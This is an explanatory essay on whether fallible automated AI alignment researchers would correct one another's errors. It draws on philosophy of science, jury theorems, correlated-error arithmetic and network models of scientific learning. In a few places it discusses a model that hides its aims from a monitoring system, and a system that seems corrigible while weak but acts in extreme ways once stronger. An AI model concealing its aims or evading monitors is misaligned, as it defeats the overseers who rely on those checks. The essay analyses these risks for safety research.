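# Self-correction in human science as a model for fallible AI researchers

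## What self-correction means and why plans for AI research depend on it

Self-correction in science is the process of a research community finding its own errors, making them known and no longer relying on them. For well over a century, philosophers and scientists have offered it as a reason to trust science even though individual scientists are often wrong. Some AI safety plans now rely on the same reasoning. They would have AI systems take over much of alignment research, which is research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, and on checking that they do. An automated alignment researcher is an AI agent that proposes, runs and reports such research with little human help. These agents are expected to make mistakes, so the plans depend on whether the joint work of many of them would become more or less correct over time.

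Whether AI researchers' errors get corrected matters because people would use their work to reach an overall safety assessment. This is a judgement, based on a whole body of research, of how likely a new AI system is to be safe. The assessment is worth having if most of the errors in that research get corrected. But if the errors accumulate in one direction, a developer could release a dangerous system with impressive evidence that it is safe.

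### From one corrigible system to many researchers

In an early essay on the subject, *Corrigibility* (2017), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that an AI system need not start out perfect if it is corrigible, meaning that it helps, or at least does not resist, people's efforts to correct it. He used the word broadly, for a system that helps its overseers find out whether they built the right thing, fix their mistakes and stay in control. An ordinary agent with slightly wrong preferences would build successors that share those preferences, so the distortion would persist or grow. A corrigible agent may also know its overseer's preferences only roughly, but it knows that the overseer would want it to understand them better. It therefore builds successors that come closer to what the overseer wants, and they do the same. Christiano called this a "broad basin of attraction" and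 compared it to walking along the bottom of a ravine instead of along a balance beam.

Christiano acknowledged that his argument was informal, that some small changes to a system would still push it out of the basin, and that a system that learns corrigibility from training can fail wherever the learning fails. He also addressed an objection from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a more pessimistic writer on AI: a system might seem corrigible while it is weaker than humans, then behave in extreme ways when it becomes more intelligent and reconsiders the same principle. Christiano was unpersuaded because he expected corrigibility to shape how the system reasons, rather than to be a rule that the system would look up and reinterpret.

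All of this concerns the motives of one system and of the systems it builds or becomes part of. Plans for automated research also need a population of agents to correct its mistakes about facts, such as whether a training method works or whether a test detects deception. A researcher with excellent motives can be wrong about those, and wanting to improve doesn't help an agent that cannot tell an improvement from a step backwards. Many running copies of an AI model, called instances, can also share the same trained weights, the numbers that fix how the model behaves, so what one instance overlooks, the others may well overlook too. Statisticians call this correlated error, the tendency of two judges or studies to be wrong together more often than chance would produce. Christiano's basin, by itself, gives no reason to expect that kind of error to shrink.

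### How much research AI already does

AI systems already do a good deal of research at the leading laboratories, though how much is hard to establish from outside. Between August and October 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to AI assistance, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, who adds that estimates of the speed-up range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found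 most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

Anthropic made its own statement on November 10, writing in an amended prospectus for its stock market listing that it had met a threshold in its safety policy. It based this judgment on its overall rate of progress and on what it expects from future models, rather than on what it has observed from current ones. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the threshold is two years' worth of progress in one year, with automation plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain. Anthropic also warned in the filing that it may lose visibility into some of its own processes as Claude does more of the work.

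Full automation is still some way off. METR believed that AI could not yet make highly significant and fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although Chan and Huamani add that Anthropic's researchers described signs that this could change soon. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024, but Kwa (2026) points out that this does not mean they did eight times as much research.

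The speed-up has mostly been measured on tasks that a program or another model can grade. Much of alignment research consists of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear success criteria and on which experts may disagree. Fast progress on gradable tasks is therefore only weak evidence that AI researchers would notice their errors on fuzzy ones.

### Four steps of correction

Suppose an automated researcher reports that a new training method halves the rate at which a model deceives its users, and forty later projects adopt the method. In fact the test questions had leaked into the training data, and the method does very little. Correction then takes four steps:

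1. Detection: someone notices the error, for instance by finding the test questions in the training data.
2. Disclosure: the finder makes it known where the people and agents who use the claim will see it.
3. Abandonment: the forty projects stop relying on the claim.
4. Replacement: a better answer takes its place, such as a sound estimate of what the method really does.

The process can stall at any step. An agent may find the leak and quietly switch to another method. A journal may retract a paper, formally telling readers to stop relying on it, while other authors keep citing it. And a field may replace one false claim with another. There is no reason to expect a population of AI agents to be equally good at all four steps. Software could in principle alert every project that relied on a withdrawn result within minutes, which human science has never managed, but this wouldn't help if no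 agent had detected the error.

Whether a check finds an error also depends on the kind of check. Reproduction means recomputing a published result from the original data, with or without the original code. Replication means testing the claim again with new data. In the example, a reproduction would return the same wrong number because the leak is in the data, but a replication with fresh test questions would probably expose the leak.

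Convergence is a separate matter from correction. A community converges when it settles on one answer, which may be true or false. Agreement is evidence of truth only so far as the researchers would have disagreed had the answer been false. By Bayes' rule, the odds that an answer is true, once everyone agrees on it, are the earlier odds multiplied by

P(agreement if true) / P(agreement if false).

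If the earlier odds are even and the researchers agree on 90% of true answers and 30% of false ones, agreement is 3 times as likely for a true answer as for a false one, and it raises the probability of truth from 50% to 75%. If they share a blind spot and agree on 80% of false answers instead, the ratio falls to 1.125 and the probability rises to only about 53%. A decisive test helps most in such a case, because it makes it hard for a false answer to keep everyone's agreement. A test is decisive if its result, from an observation or experiment, would lead most informed people to drop one of the rival answers.

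### Grounds for confidence

In "How to Make Our Ideas Clear" (1878), the American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce described the true opinion as the one on which all who investigate are fated to agree in the end. He thought that investigators start from different views, but that a reality independent of what anyone thinks leads them to the same conclusion. This works best for sampling. Someone who estimates the share of white beans in a sack from one handful will probably be off, but further handfuls, fairly drawn, bring the estimate as close as one likes. They don't help if they all come from the top of a badly mixed sack. The philosopher Larry Laudan later objected that Peirce had made his case only for estimates of this sort. Refuting a theory about hidden causes, Laudan argued, does not provide a procedure for finding a better one, so scientists may detect an error without being able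 to replace the theory. Peirce himself granted that human perversity could delay agreement indefinitely, or even lead the whole human race to accept an arbitrary proposition for as long as it lasts. Because his assurance is only about the long run, a developer who has to decide about a release this year cannot rely on it.

Karl Popper argued in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* (1934) that no number of observations can prove a general law but a single contrary observation can contradict it, so scientists should propose bold theories and try hard to refute them. He did not need individual scientists to be impartial, because he traced scientific objectivity to public criticism among rivals in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945). This is encouraging for anyone who plans to use flawed researchers. Refuting a theory is difficult, however, because an experiment also tests many assumptions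 about instruments and conditions, as the physicist Pierre Duhem had pointed out before Popper. When a prediction fails, logic alone does not show whether the theory or one of these assumptions is wrong. Popper responded with a rule that scientists should not rescue a theory with excuses made up for the occasion. Refutation therefore depends on researchers following this rule and on there being a test that the theory could fail.

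The sociologist Robert Merton believed the safeguard lay in institutions. In a 1942 essay, he named organised scepticism as one of four norms of science, alongside common ownership of findings, impersonal standards for judging claims, and disinterestedness. Organised scepticism means that scientists withhold judgement until the evidence is in and examine claims whatever their origin. Merton believed that fraud was very rare in science because results are open to checking by expert colleagues, not because scientists are unusually honest. The protection therefore depends on how well results are checked. If scientists gain nothing by checking a colleague's results, scepticism may survive as an ideal but have little effect in practice.

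The philosopher Helen Longino argued in *Science as Social Knowledge* (1990) that data support a hypothesis only in combination with background assumptions, and that people don't notice an assumption they all share. A community uncovers such assumptions through criticism from people who do not hold them. She set four conditions for this criticism to work: recognised places for criticism, shared standards for judging it, a community that changes its beliefs in response, and equality of intellectual authority. Of the four thinkers, Longino is the most directly relevant to AI populations, because a thousand instances of one model could criticise one another at length and still never question something they all picked up in the same training.

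### Doubts about self-correction as a default

In *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting*, John Ioannidis (2012), a physician and statistician at Stanford, disputed the idea that correction happens by default. He argued that even if science tends towards the truth in the very long run, its credibility, meaning the proportion of results that are correct, can fall for long periods. He did not think computers and airplanes refuted this, because the number of correct results can rise while the number of wrong ones rises faster. He also thought that researchers in a field that has gone wrong may feel quite secure, and gave the example of phrenology, the reading of character from bumps on the skull.

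His main exhibit was psychology. Take 1,000 hypotheses of which 100 are true. If studies have a 35% chance of detecting a true effect, they yield 35 correct discoveries; at the usual 5% rate of false alarms, the 900 false hypotheses yield another 45. So 45 of 80 claimed discoveries, or 56%, are wrong. Ioannidis took this figure from other psychologists and combined it with a survey of the 100 most-cited psychology journals, in which only 1.07% of papers were replications. Allowing generously for attempts to replicate about 4% of discoveries, he arrived at these rough shares of all claimed discoveries:

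| | Replication gets it right | Replication gets it wrong | No replication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery is true | at most 1% | far below 1% | 43% |
| Discovery is false | at most 1% | 2% | 53% |

The lower left cell shows self-correction in the strict sense. The 2% beside it comes from replications that repeat the original error, often because the same investigators, or others loyal to the same theory, ran them.

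The table is more an illustration than a measurement. Its figure of 56% false discoveries depends on the assumption that one hypothesis in ten is true; if half were true, the figure would be about 12%. Ioannidis acknowledged that unchallenged false findings might make up anything from 30% to 95% in different subfields. Large replication projects have since tested published findings directly, and many did not hold up. Ioannidis's list of obstacles, which depends less on the arithmetic, includes publication bias (the tendency for positive results to be published more often than negative ones), small studies, data that outsiders cannot get, and editors and reviewers who look down on replication. He added that refutations attract researchers when they are quick to obtain and the original claim is famous. That is modestly good news for AI research, where rerunning an experiment can be inexpensive.

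In "Where Are the Self-Correcting Mechanisms in Science?" (2022), the psychologists Simine Vazire and Alex Holcombe argued that whether a field corrects itself is a factual question about that field, which the reputation of science as a whole cannot settle. They judged journal peer review and university committees inadequate as mechanisms, and asked for signs that an outsider can observe. These signs fall under transparency, meaning whether others can see the data and methods, and critical appraisal, meaning whether anyone actually examines and criticises the work. A field that cannot show them has not earned the credibility that people extend to science. The same standard is easy to apply to AI researchers, because people can keep and search their logs. The signs still need careful interpretation, since a field with few published corrections may have few errors or may have nobody looking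 for them.

### Checking a claim and building on it

Scientists often find errors without looking for them. For "Self-correction in science" (2021), the sociologists David Peterson and Aaron Panofsky interviewed 60 reviewing editors of the journal *Science* and distinguished two motives for repeating a study. In a diagnostic replication, the researcher follows the original procedure closely to learn whether the claim is true. In an integrative replication, the researcher wants to use the result, say a technique for growing a certain kind of cell, and has to get it working first. If it does not work, the researcher changes the procedure or gives up and tries something else.

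Integrative replication, in which researchers test a finding by trying to build on it, takes little extra work because they would be doing that work anyway. It also concentrates on the findings that others most want to use. This may be why many scientists feel that their field corrects itself even though hardly anyone in it publishes replications. But when an attempt fails, it is unclear whether the original claim is false or the new researchers lack a skill that the first laboratory had. Researchers who give up also have little reason to write about it, so the problems they find often go unreported, and the next laboratory wastes months on the same attempt.

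Automated researchers that build on one another's code would get much integrative checking. A false claim that a method makes training faster would soon be exposed, because training would not get faster. False claims about safety are harder to catch this way. If agents wrongly conclude that a monitoring system would catch a model that hides its aims, later projects can build on that conclusion for months without anything breaking, because the event that would expose the mistake is the one everyone is trying to prevent. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, has similarly argued that alignment lacks safe feedback. Someone has to check such claims deliberately and know what a failure would look like.

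## Models of group judgement: what more judges add when their errors are shared

In the simplest models of group judgement, several judges each vote once on a question with two possible answers, one of them correct. These models show how much a ninth or a thousandth judge adds to the group's accuracy, and how sharply that contribution falls when judges tend to make the same mistakes. They leave out research, so they cannot show how a community learns from new evidence.

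### Condorcet's jury theorem

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published the founding result in 1785. He assumed that every judge has the same probability p of being right, that p is greater than one half, and that the judges are independent, so that knowing whether one is right gives no information about the others. The majority then becomes more likely to be right as the group grows (counting only odd sizes, to avoid ties), and its chance of being right approaches certainty. For n judges, that chance is the sum of

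C(n, k) p^k (1 − p)^(n − k)

over every k greater than n/2, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k judges from n.

If nine judges are each right 70% of the time, their majority is right 90.1% of the time. With three judges the figure is 78.4%, and with twenty-five it is 98.3%. The majority improves because, as the group grows, the share of correct votes settles close to 70%, which is more than half. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, a majority of nine is right 27% of the time, and adding judges makes it worse. Taken at face value, the theorem implies that a developer could make up for mediocre AI checkers by running more of them.

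### When the same thing misleads every judge

The independence assumption is usually the problem. Judges who vote in secret and do not confer can still have linked votes, because they share witnesses, concepts and methods, or even the same hot and noisy room, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, by Dietrich and List, argues that jurors in court, and the members of many expert panels, all see a single body of evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding more jurors does not correct the error.

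Suppose all the judges accept a false premise that misleads them on the same 20% of questions. On the other 80%, each is independently right 87.5% of the time. Each judge is still right 70% of the time overall (0.8 × 0.875), so testing the judges one at a time would not distinguish them from the first group. But a majority of nine is right 79.8% of the time instead of 90.1%, and adding more judges cannot raise that above 80%.

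Unanimity also loses most of its value as evidence. Nine independent judges rarely all agree, but when they do, they are right more than 99.9% of the time. With the shared premise, a unanimous verdict is right only about 55% of the time, because the premise produces nearly half of all unanimous verdicts. If at least one judge dissents, the majority is right more than 99% of the time, because dissent is a sign that the premise is not at work. Real blind spots are seldom this complete, but a majority with some dissent may still be better evidence than a consensus among checkers.

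The theorem can be applied separately to each set of shared circumstances, since any error that remains among judges with the same evidence and premises may well be independent. But it then requires every judge to be right more than half the time in each set of circumstances, including those in which the evidence misleads everyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a fundamental tension between independence and competence. It also presents a more modest theorem by Franz Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann. For a very large group, the probability that the majority is right equals the probability that the shared circumstances favour the truth, plus half the probability that they favour neither answer. Adding judges cannot raise this limit, though better evidence can. The closest thing to an exception is a group whose members each gather their own evidence, such as chemists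 who run separate tests on a liquid, but even they may all trust the same faulty protocol.

### The effective number of judges

The effective number of judges is the number of independent judges who would carry as much information as a given group whose errors are correlated. If r is the average correlation between the errors of two judges, it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)r).

The formula is derived from the variance of an average. The average of n independent errors, each with variance v, has variance v/n. If the errors have correlation r, the variance is v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, and the effective number is the number of independent errors whose average would have the same variance. Nine judges count as nine when r is 0, as one when r is 1, and as about two when r is about 0.44, because 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) is 1.99. If r is positive, the effective number never exceeds 1/r, so at a correlation of 0.44 even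 a thousand judges count as fewer than 2.3 independent ones.

Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026), in *Wavering Oracles*, applied the formula to seven older language models whose errors on multiple-choice questions had an average correlation of 0.285, and found that the seven counted as 2.58 independent models. They call the formula a heuristic, with good reason, because a majority vote can behave differently from an average. In the example of the false premise, r is 0.58 and nine judges count as only 1.6 independent judges, yet their majority vote does slightly better than that of three independent judges.

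Correlations between pairs also leave out much of how a whole group goes wrong. Consider a third group, whose members are all certain to be right on four-sevenths of questions and independently right only 30% of the time on the rest, which are subtly misleading. Each judge is again right 70% of the time, and r is 0.57, almost the same as with the false premise. But here extra judges do harm:

| How often the majority is right | 1 judge | 3 judges | 9 judges | Limit |
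|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent judges | 70% | 78.4% | 90.1% | 100% |
| False premise on 20% of questions | 70% | 76.6% | 79.8% | 80% |
| Misleading questions, 43% of the total | 70% | 66.4% | 61.4% | 57.1% |

The formula also ignores differences in ability. The best of the seven models that Nee and colleagues examined was right on 95.3% of the questions, but the most popular answer among all seven was right on only 88.6%, because the weaker models could outvote the strongest. A more practical difficulty is that calculating r requires knowing which answers were wrong. Open research questions, unlike exam questions, have no answer key, so the errors that every judge shares are also the hardest to count.

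### Whether diversity can outweigh ability

One remedy for shared errors is to choose people who differ. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, argued that this can work better than choosing the most able people. They simulated a search for high values around a ring of 2,000 points, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Every agent was a simple rule made of three different step lengths. An agent with the steps 3, 7 and 12 checks the point 3 places ahead and moves there if its value is higher. It then does the same with 7 and 12, each time from its current position, and keeps cycling through the steps until none of them finds a higher value. In a group, the next agent starts where the last one got stuck.

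With steps of up to 20 places, there are 6,840 possible agents. Ten chosen at random reached an average value of 96.1, against 93.5 for the ten that did best alone. The random group did better because a group gets stuck only where every member is stuck, and the best agents tend to resemble one another. The agents also differed little in ability. In one run with shorter steps, the best scored 87.3 alone and the worst 84.3, so a group chosen at random was only slightly less skilled.

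Hong and Page also proved that, for some group sizes, a randomly drawn group outperforms an equally large group of the best agents from a larger draw. This holds if no agent ever makes a solution worse, no agent always finds the best solution, some other agent can improve the solution whenever one gets stuck short of the best, and one agent is more able than all the others.

The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem does little more than restate its assumptions. She explained the proof with a die whose six faces stand for six agents. Fifty throws will almost certainly include every agent, and by assumption all six together always find the best solution. In 10,000 throws, the most able agent turns up more than fifty times, so the "best fifty" are all copies of that agent, and by assumption they do no better than one copy. Nobody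 hires staff this way, and Thompson concluded that the theorem has no application to hiring. However, a developer might deploy its best model in a fairly similar way, by running many copies of it. The comparison is imperfect because copies of a language model can divide up the work and often give different answers to the same question.

Thompson also reran the simulation and got the same result for random groups. But groups chosen for maximum diversity did worse than the median of 200 random groups, so she concluded that the benefit comes from randomness, not diversity. The problem may lie as much in the measure of diversity as in the idea that diversity helps. Hong and Page compared step lengths position by position, so the same three steps in a different order could count as completely different. Three of the ten best agents in Thompson's run used the steps 6, 10 and 17 in different orders,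 which fits the original explanation that the best agents resemble one another.

Later simulations suggest that the result is fragile. If nearby points have similar values, as solutions to real problems often do, groups of the best agents outperform diverse groups, although a larger pool of possible rules can restore the diverse groups' advantage. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, by Samuli Reijula and Jaakko Kuorikoski, replicates the models and reasonably concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that these models do not reliably show whether or when it does.

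A further limit matters more for correcting errors. Diversity makes it more likely that someone in the group has the right answer, but the group must also have some way to recognise it. The agents on the ring can read off the exact value of any point, so once one of them finds an improvement, the whole group accepts it. Judges can't check answers this way. At least one of the seven models that Nee and colleagues tested had the right answer to 99.8% of the questions, but the vote still got more than a tenth of the questions wrong.

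### How competition for credit spreads scientists out

A choice that is rational for each scientist may not be best for the community. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagined chemists who want to know the structure of a molecule and agree that one of two methods is more promising. If each chemist picks that method, nobody tries the other, and the community may fail to find the structure even though the other method could have revealed it.

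In his first model, n workers give a method a chance of success of p(1 − e^(−kn)), which rises quickly at first and then levels off at p. For simplicity, at most one method can work. If N chemists are available and p₁ is larger than p₂, the best number to put on the first method is

n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k,

unless this is more than N, in which case all of them should use it. Take 100 chemists, with k = 0.1, p₁ = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.3. If all of them use the better method, the community succeeds 60% of the time. If it assigns 53 to that method and 47 to the other, it succeeds 89.4% of the time.

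Kitcher then supposed that the chemists care only about winning a prize, and that everyone using the successful method has an equal chance of getting it. Each chemist's chance falls as more people use the same method, so some switch to the less promising one until nobody can gain by switching. With these numbers, 68 chemists end up on the more promising method and 32 on the other, and the community succeeds 88.7% of the time. This is within a percentage point of the ideal, whereas the high-minded chemists fall nearly thirty points short of it.

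This does not always work. If a method needs a critical mass of workers before it has much chance of success, one scientist who switches to it alone gains nothing, and a large community can stay stuck on another method. Kitcher thought that laboratory heads who move whole teams at once could help. He also imagined a philosopher-monarch who assigns scientists to methods. A developer with thousands of AI agents is close to that position, provided it can judge how promising the methods are.

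Michael Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used similar reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. He argued that this works well when a second success adds little to the first, because it draws more researchers to the most promising programmes while leaving some on the others. But a second success adds little only if the first was real. Romero (2017), in *Novelty vs. Replicability*, objected that scientists establish priority by publishing, and that reviewers do not repeat the experiments. A scientist can therefore get all the credit for a finding that would not replicate, while a colleague who checks it gets very little. Kitcher had assumed that everyone can recognise whether an answer is correct, which is reasonable for the structure of a molecule but much less so for a claim that a model has no hidden aims.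 Competition for credit may therefore spread researchers over many approaches but leave few checking the results.

### Rules that suit an individual and rules that suit a group

Mayo-Wilson, Zollman and Danks generalise the point in *The Independence Thesis*. Their thesis is that rational individuals can form an irrational group, and irrational individuals can form a rational one. This is unrelated to independence in Condorcet's sense. In their model, researchers repeatedly choose which of several theories to work on, and see their own results and those of their neighbours in a network. A method for choosing succeeds if the chance of choosing the best theory approaches one in the long run.

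A researcher whose method would find the best theory if she worked alone can miss it when she has a colleague. Suppose she normally works on whichever theory has done best so far, but at stage n picks one at random with probability 1/n. The sum of these probabilities grows without limit, so she keeps returning to every theory and eventually finds the best. Now suppose that she experiments less when she can see other people's results, which sounds reasonable, and that with one equally active colleague the probability becomes 1/n². These probabilities add up to only about 1.6, so she can expect fewer than two random choices however long she works. If early results happen to make the best theory look bad, she and her colleague may both drop it for good.

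The reverse case is a group of partisans. Each has a favourite theory, works on it with probability 1/n, and otherwise works on whichever theory has done best so far. A partisan working alone can get stuck on an inferior theory because she never tries the rest. But if every theory has a partisan, someone keeps testing the best one, and the evidence for it gradually spreads through the network.

A group will find the best theory if each member's method would find it whatever the neighbours do. This stricter standard is not necessary for the group to succeed, since the partisans succeed as a group without meeting it individually. All of these results concern the very long run, so a developer cannot use them to predict how long a group will take.

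The partisans are a reason to keep pursuing several approaches, but not much of a reason to prefer stubborn researchers in general. Rich and Liu (2024), in *The Independence Thesis in Practice*, accept that rational groups can have irrational members but are sceptical when people explain real successes this way. What looks like individual irrationality may be a form of cooperation.

### Differences in what would mislead people

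Because disagreement is easy to see, people may mistake it for the protection a group needs. The nine judges who share the false premise disagree on 56% of all questions, but the premise does no harm on any of those questions.

The majority does better if the nine judges are split into three teams of three, each with a different false premise that misleads it on its own 20% of questions. Otherwise each judge is independently right 87.5% of the time, as before. Every judge is still right 70% of the time overall and accepts a false premise just as often, but the majority is right 90% of the time instead of 80%, because the other two teams can usually outvote the misled one. As the teams grow, the majority's accuracy approaches 100%. The average correlation between errors falls from 0.58 to 0.04, and the effective number of judges rises from 1.6 to about 7.

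Diversity therefore helps correction when different things would mislead different people. The arithmetic alone cannot show which real groups have this kind of diversity. *Value of independence between experts* similarly argues that no purely formal proof can establish that more autonomous experts are more reliable, and that the case for them rests on the wider range of critical viewpoints a claim then has to survive. When people pool their sources in discussion, they become better informed but also more alike, which is a reason to record their separate judgements first.

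Disagreement is especially easy to produce with AI models, because a developer can instruct two copies of one model to argue opposite sides. Their debate does not show whether the same things would mislead both copies. A better check is to give the intended judges misleading questions with known answers and see whether they get the same ones wrong.

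## Models of learning over time: when a community settles on a false answer

Unlike a jury, which votes once on evidence it already has, researchers also decide what to test next, and those decisions determine what evidence they get. If they give up on an idea too early, they may never find out that it was right. Models that follow a community over time show several ways it can settle on a false answer, some of which require no bias or carelessness.

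### Testing only what looks better

In 1998 the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal published a model of people who learn from their own and their neighbours' results. Zollman (2007) applied it to science in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities*. In his opening example, four medical researchers have an old treatment with a known success rate and a new one that may be better or worse. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one.

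Suppose the new treatment is better, but the two researchers who try it both get discouraging results. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. If all four researchers share their results, each multiplies her odds that the treatment is better by (0.4/0.6)², or 0.44. Their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. None of them now favours the new treatment, so nobody uses it and they get no new evidence that could change their minds. When the new treatment is better, both results are discouraging 16% of the time. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only her own result, her probability would have been about 0.56 and she would have tried the treatment again.

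The full model repeats these steps with more people:

1. Each researcher starts with a random probability that the new treatment is better.
2. She uses the treatment she favours 1,000 times. The old one works 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, though for all she knows it could be 49.9%.
3. She sees her own results and those of her neighbours in a network.
4. She updates her probability by Bayes' rule and chooses again.

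The process ends when everyone uses the old treatment or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better. Zollman ran it 10,000 times for each of several networks. The complete network, where everyone sees everyone, settled much faster than the cycle, where each researcher sees only the two people beside her. But researchers in the cycle reached the right answer more often. A wheel, which is a cycle plus one person connected to everybody, fell between the two in both speed and reliability. Among all possible networks of up to six people, the denser ones also tended to be less reliable.

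Sparse networks have an advantage because a run of bad luck with the new treatment discourages everyone at once in a complete network. In a sparse network it discourages only a few people while others keep testing the treatment, and their results can later win the doubters back. Philosophers call this advantage the Zollman effect. It helps prevent the loss of a good new idea. If the old treatment is better, the community always settles on it, so the model does not explain how a false new claim gains acceptance.

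Zollman later illustrated the danger with research on peptic ulcers, which some early doctors blamed on bacteria and others on stomach acid. In 1954 the gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported that he had examined biopsies from more than 1,000 patients and found no bacteria living in the stomach, but he had used a stain that shows the relevant species poorly. On the usual account, his study led most researchers to drop the bacterial hypothesis until Robin Warren and Barry Marshall revived it decades later, which won them a Nobel Prize in 2005. Zollman suggested that medicine might have accepted the hypothesis sooner if fewer people had read Palmer, or if more had been too stubborn to believe him. In an extended version of his model, either remedy worked alone, but both together kept the community divided for too long. He concluded that a community needs transient diversity, meaning disagreement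 that lasts long enough to protect good ideas and then ends.

The history may not support him. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (2021), a digital analysis of the medical literature, suggests that Palmer's study did not have the crucial role this account gives it. If so, the case is not an example of harm from too much communication, and better examples may be hard to find.

### How far the Zollman effect reaches

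Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (2017) that the effect also depends heavily on the numbers in the model. Zollman's two treatments are almost equally good, so the better one looks worse in about 46% of trials of 1,000 uses. If it worked 52.5% of the time, it would look worse in only about 5% of them. Rosenstock and her colleagues found that, in groups of ten, the cycle's advantage was less than two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared at 52.5% and above.

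Community size also matters. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network was right in 99.1% of runs and the cycle in all of them, but the complete network took 20 rounds on average and the cycle 1,977. Sparse networks helped most when there were few researchers, little data per round and two nearly equal options, and otherwise only slowed learning.

Rosenstock and colleagues also noted that it would be odd to withhold data precisely when data are scarce. A community can instead agree on how much evidence it needs before dropping an idea, or have some members keep exploring the less popular option. Both approaches protect good ideas while letting everyone see all the data. More communication can also improve accuracy, for instance when researchers explore a lot on their own or when biased agents try to sway the community.

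Zollman now treats the difficulty of the problem as central. In his 2025 survey of the field, *Beliefs and Social Networks*, he wrote that diversity of opinion or behaviour has little value on easy problems and that the ways of preserving it can slow agreement or polarise a community. He also cited several laboratory experiments in which groups searching for good solutions sometimes did better with limited information. The effect is therefore probably real, but it is a weak argument for keeping researchers apart.

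AI agents that write all their results to a common log would form a complete network, perhaps a very large one. The reassuring figures for 100 researchers assume that each researcher's results are an independent sample, but results from agents that share a faulty test would not be independent.

### When negative results go missing

Researchers in Zollman's model see all of their neighbours' results, but journal readers see only results that someone has written up and an editor has accepted. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models how this selection affects belief in a single claim. In the model, researchers test the claim repeatedly. Journals publish every positive result but only some of the negative ones, and readers update their belief as if every result had been published. The process stops when belief is high enough for the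 community to accept the claim as fact or low enough for the community to reject it.

Suppose tests have a false-positive rate of 5% and a power of 80%, meaning they detect a true effect 80% of the time. A positive result is then 0.80/0.05 = 16 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, so readers multiply their odds that the claim is true by 16. A negative result has a probability of 0.20 if the claim is true and 0.95 if it is false, so readers multiply their odds by 0.20/0.95, or about 0.21.

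Suppose scientists test a false claim 100 times and get 5 positive results by chance and 95 negative ones. The five positives multiply the odds that the claim is true by about a million (16⁵). If journals publish all 95 negatives, these far outweigh the positives. If they publish nine, the negatives divide the odds by about 1.2 million, and readers end up almost where they began. If they publish only five negatives, the odds rise more than 400-fold, which raises a reader's belief in the claim from 10% to 98%.

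In general, belief in a false claim has no tendency to rise or fall when journals publish a share s of negative results such that

0.05 × ln 16 + 0.95 × s × ln(0.20/0.95) = 0,

which gives s = 9.4%. The table shows what happens on either side of that value. Its last column is the typical (geometric mean) factor by which one published test changes the odds.

| Share of negative results published | Share of published tests that are positive | Change in the odds of a false claim |
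|---|---|---|
| 100% | 5% | × 0.26 |
| 20% | 21% | × 0.52 |
| 10% | 34% | × 0.94 |
| 5% | 51% | × 1.94 |

This arithmetic follows only the average change in belief, but luck also has a large effect on which threshold a claim reaches first. Nissen and colleagues calculated the chance of each outcome. Suppose belief starts at 10%, and the community accepts a claim at 99.9% and rejects it at 0.1%. If journals published 9.4% of negative results, the balance point, a false claim would still be accepted about a third of the time. If they published all negative results, it would be accepted less than once in 9,000 times. The balance point also depends on the quality of the tests. With a false-positive rate of 20% and a power of 60%, as in one of Nissen and colleagues' illustrations, journals would have to publish about 40% of negative results just to keep average belief in a false claim from rising.

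Publication rates this low do occur. Nissen and his colleagues cited a review of antidepressant trials registered with the US drug regulator, which found that journals published 37 of 38 positive trials as positive but only 3 of 24 negative trials as negative. The rate for negative trials, 12.5%, is just above the balance point in the example. Journals published another five of the negative trials as if they were positive. If the same happened to a false claim in the example, readers would see about two positive reports for every negative one and belief would climb quickly, so presenting failures as successes can do more damage than hiding them.

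The most important assumption is that readers don't allow for unpublished results. A reader who knew that journals publish 10% of negative results would multiply the odds that a hypothesis is true by only 2.8 for each published positive result, and by 0.04 for each published negative one. Her belief would then tend towards the truth, though more slowly than with full publication. People can seldom know what share of negative results a field of human science publishes, but they could know it for AI agents if every experiment was logged from the start and nobody could run one outside the log.

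A less demanding remedy in the paper is to make negative results easier to publish as a claim nears acceptance. Those results still have to spread after publication. Zollman describes a model by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor in which only people who have already picked up a false idea take up and pass on its correction, so the correction spreads less widely than the error did.

### When success spreads the wrong methods

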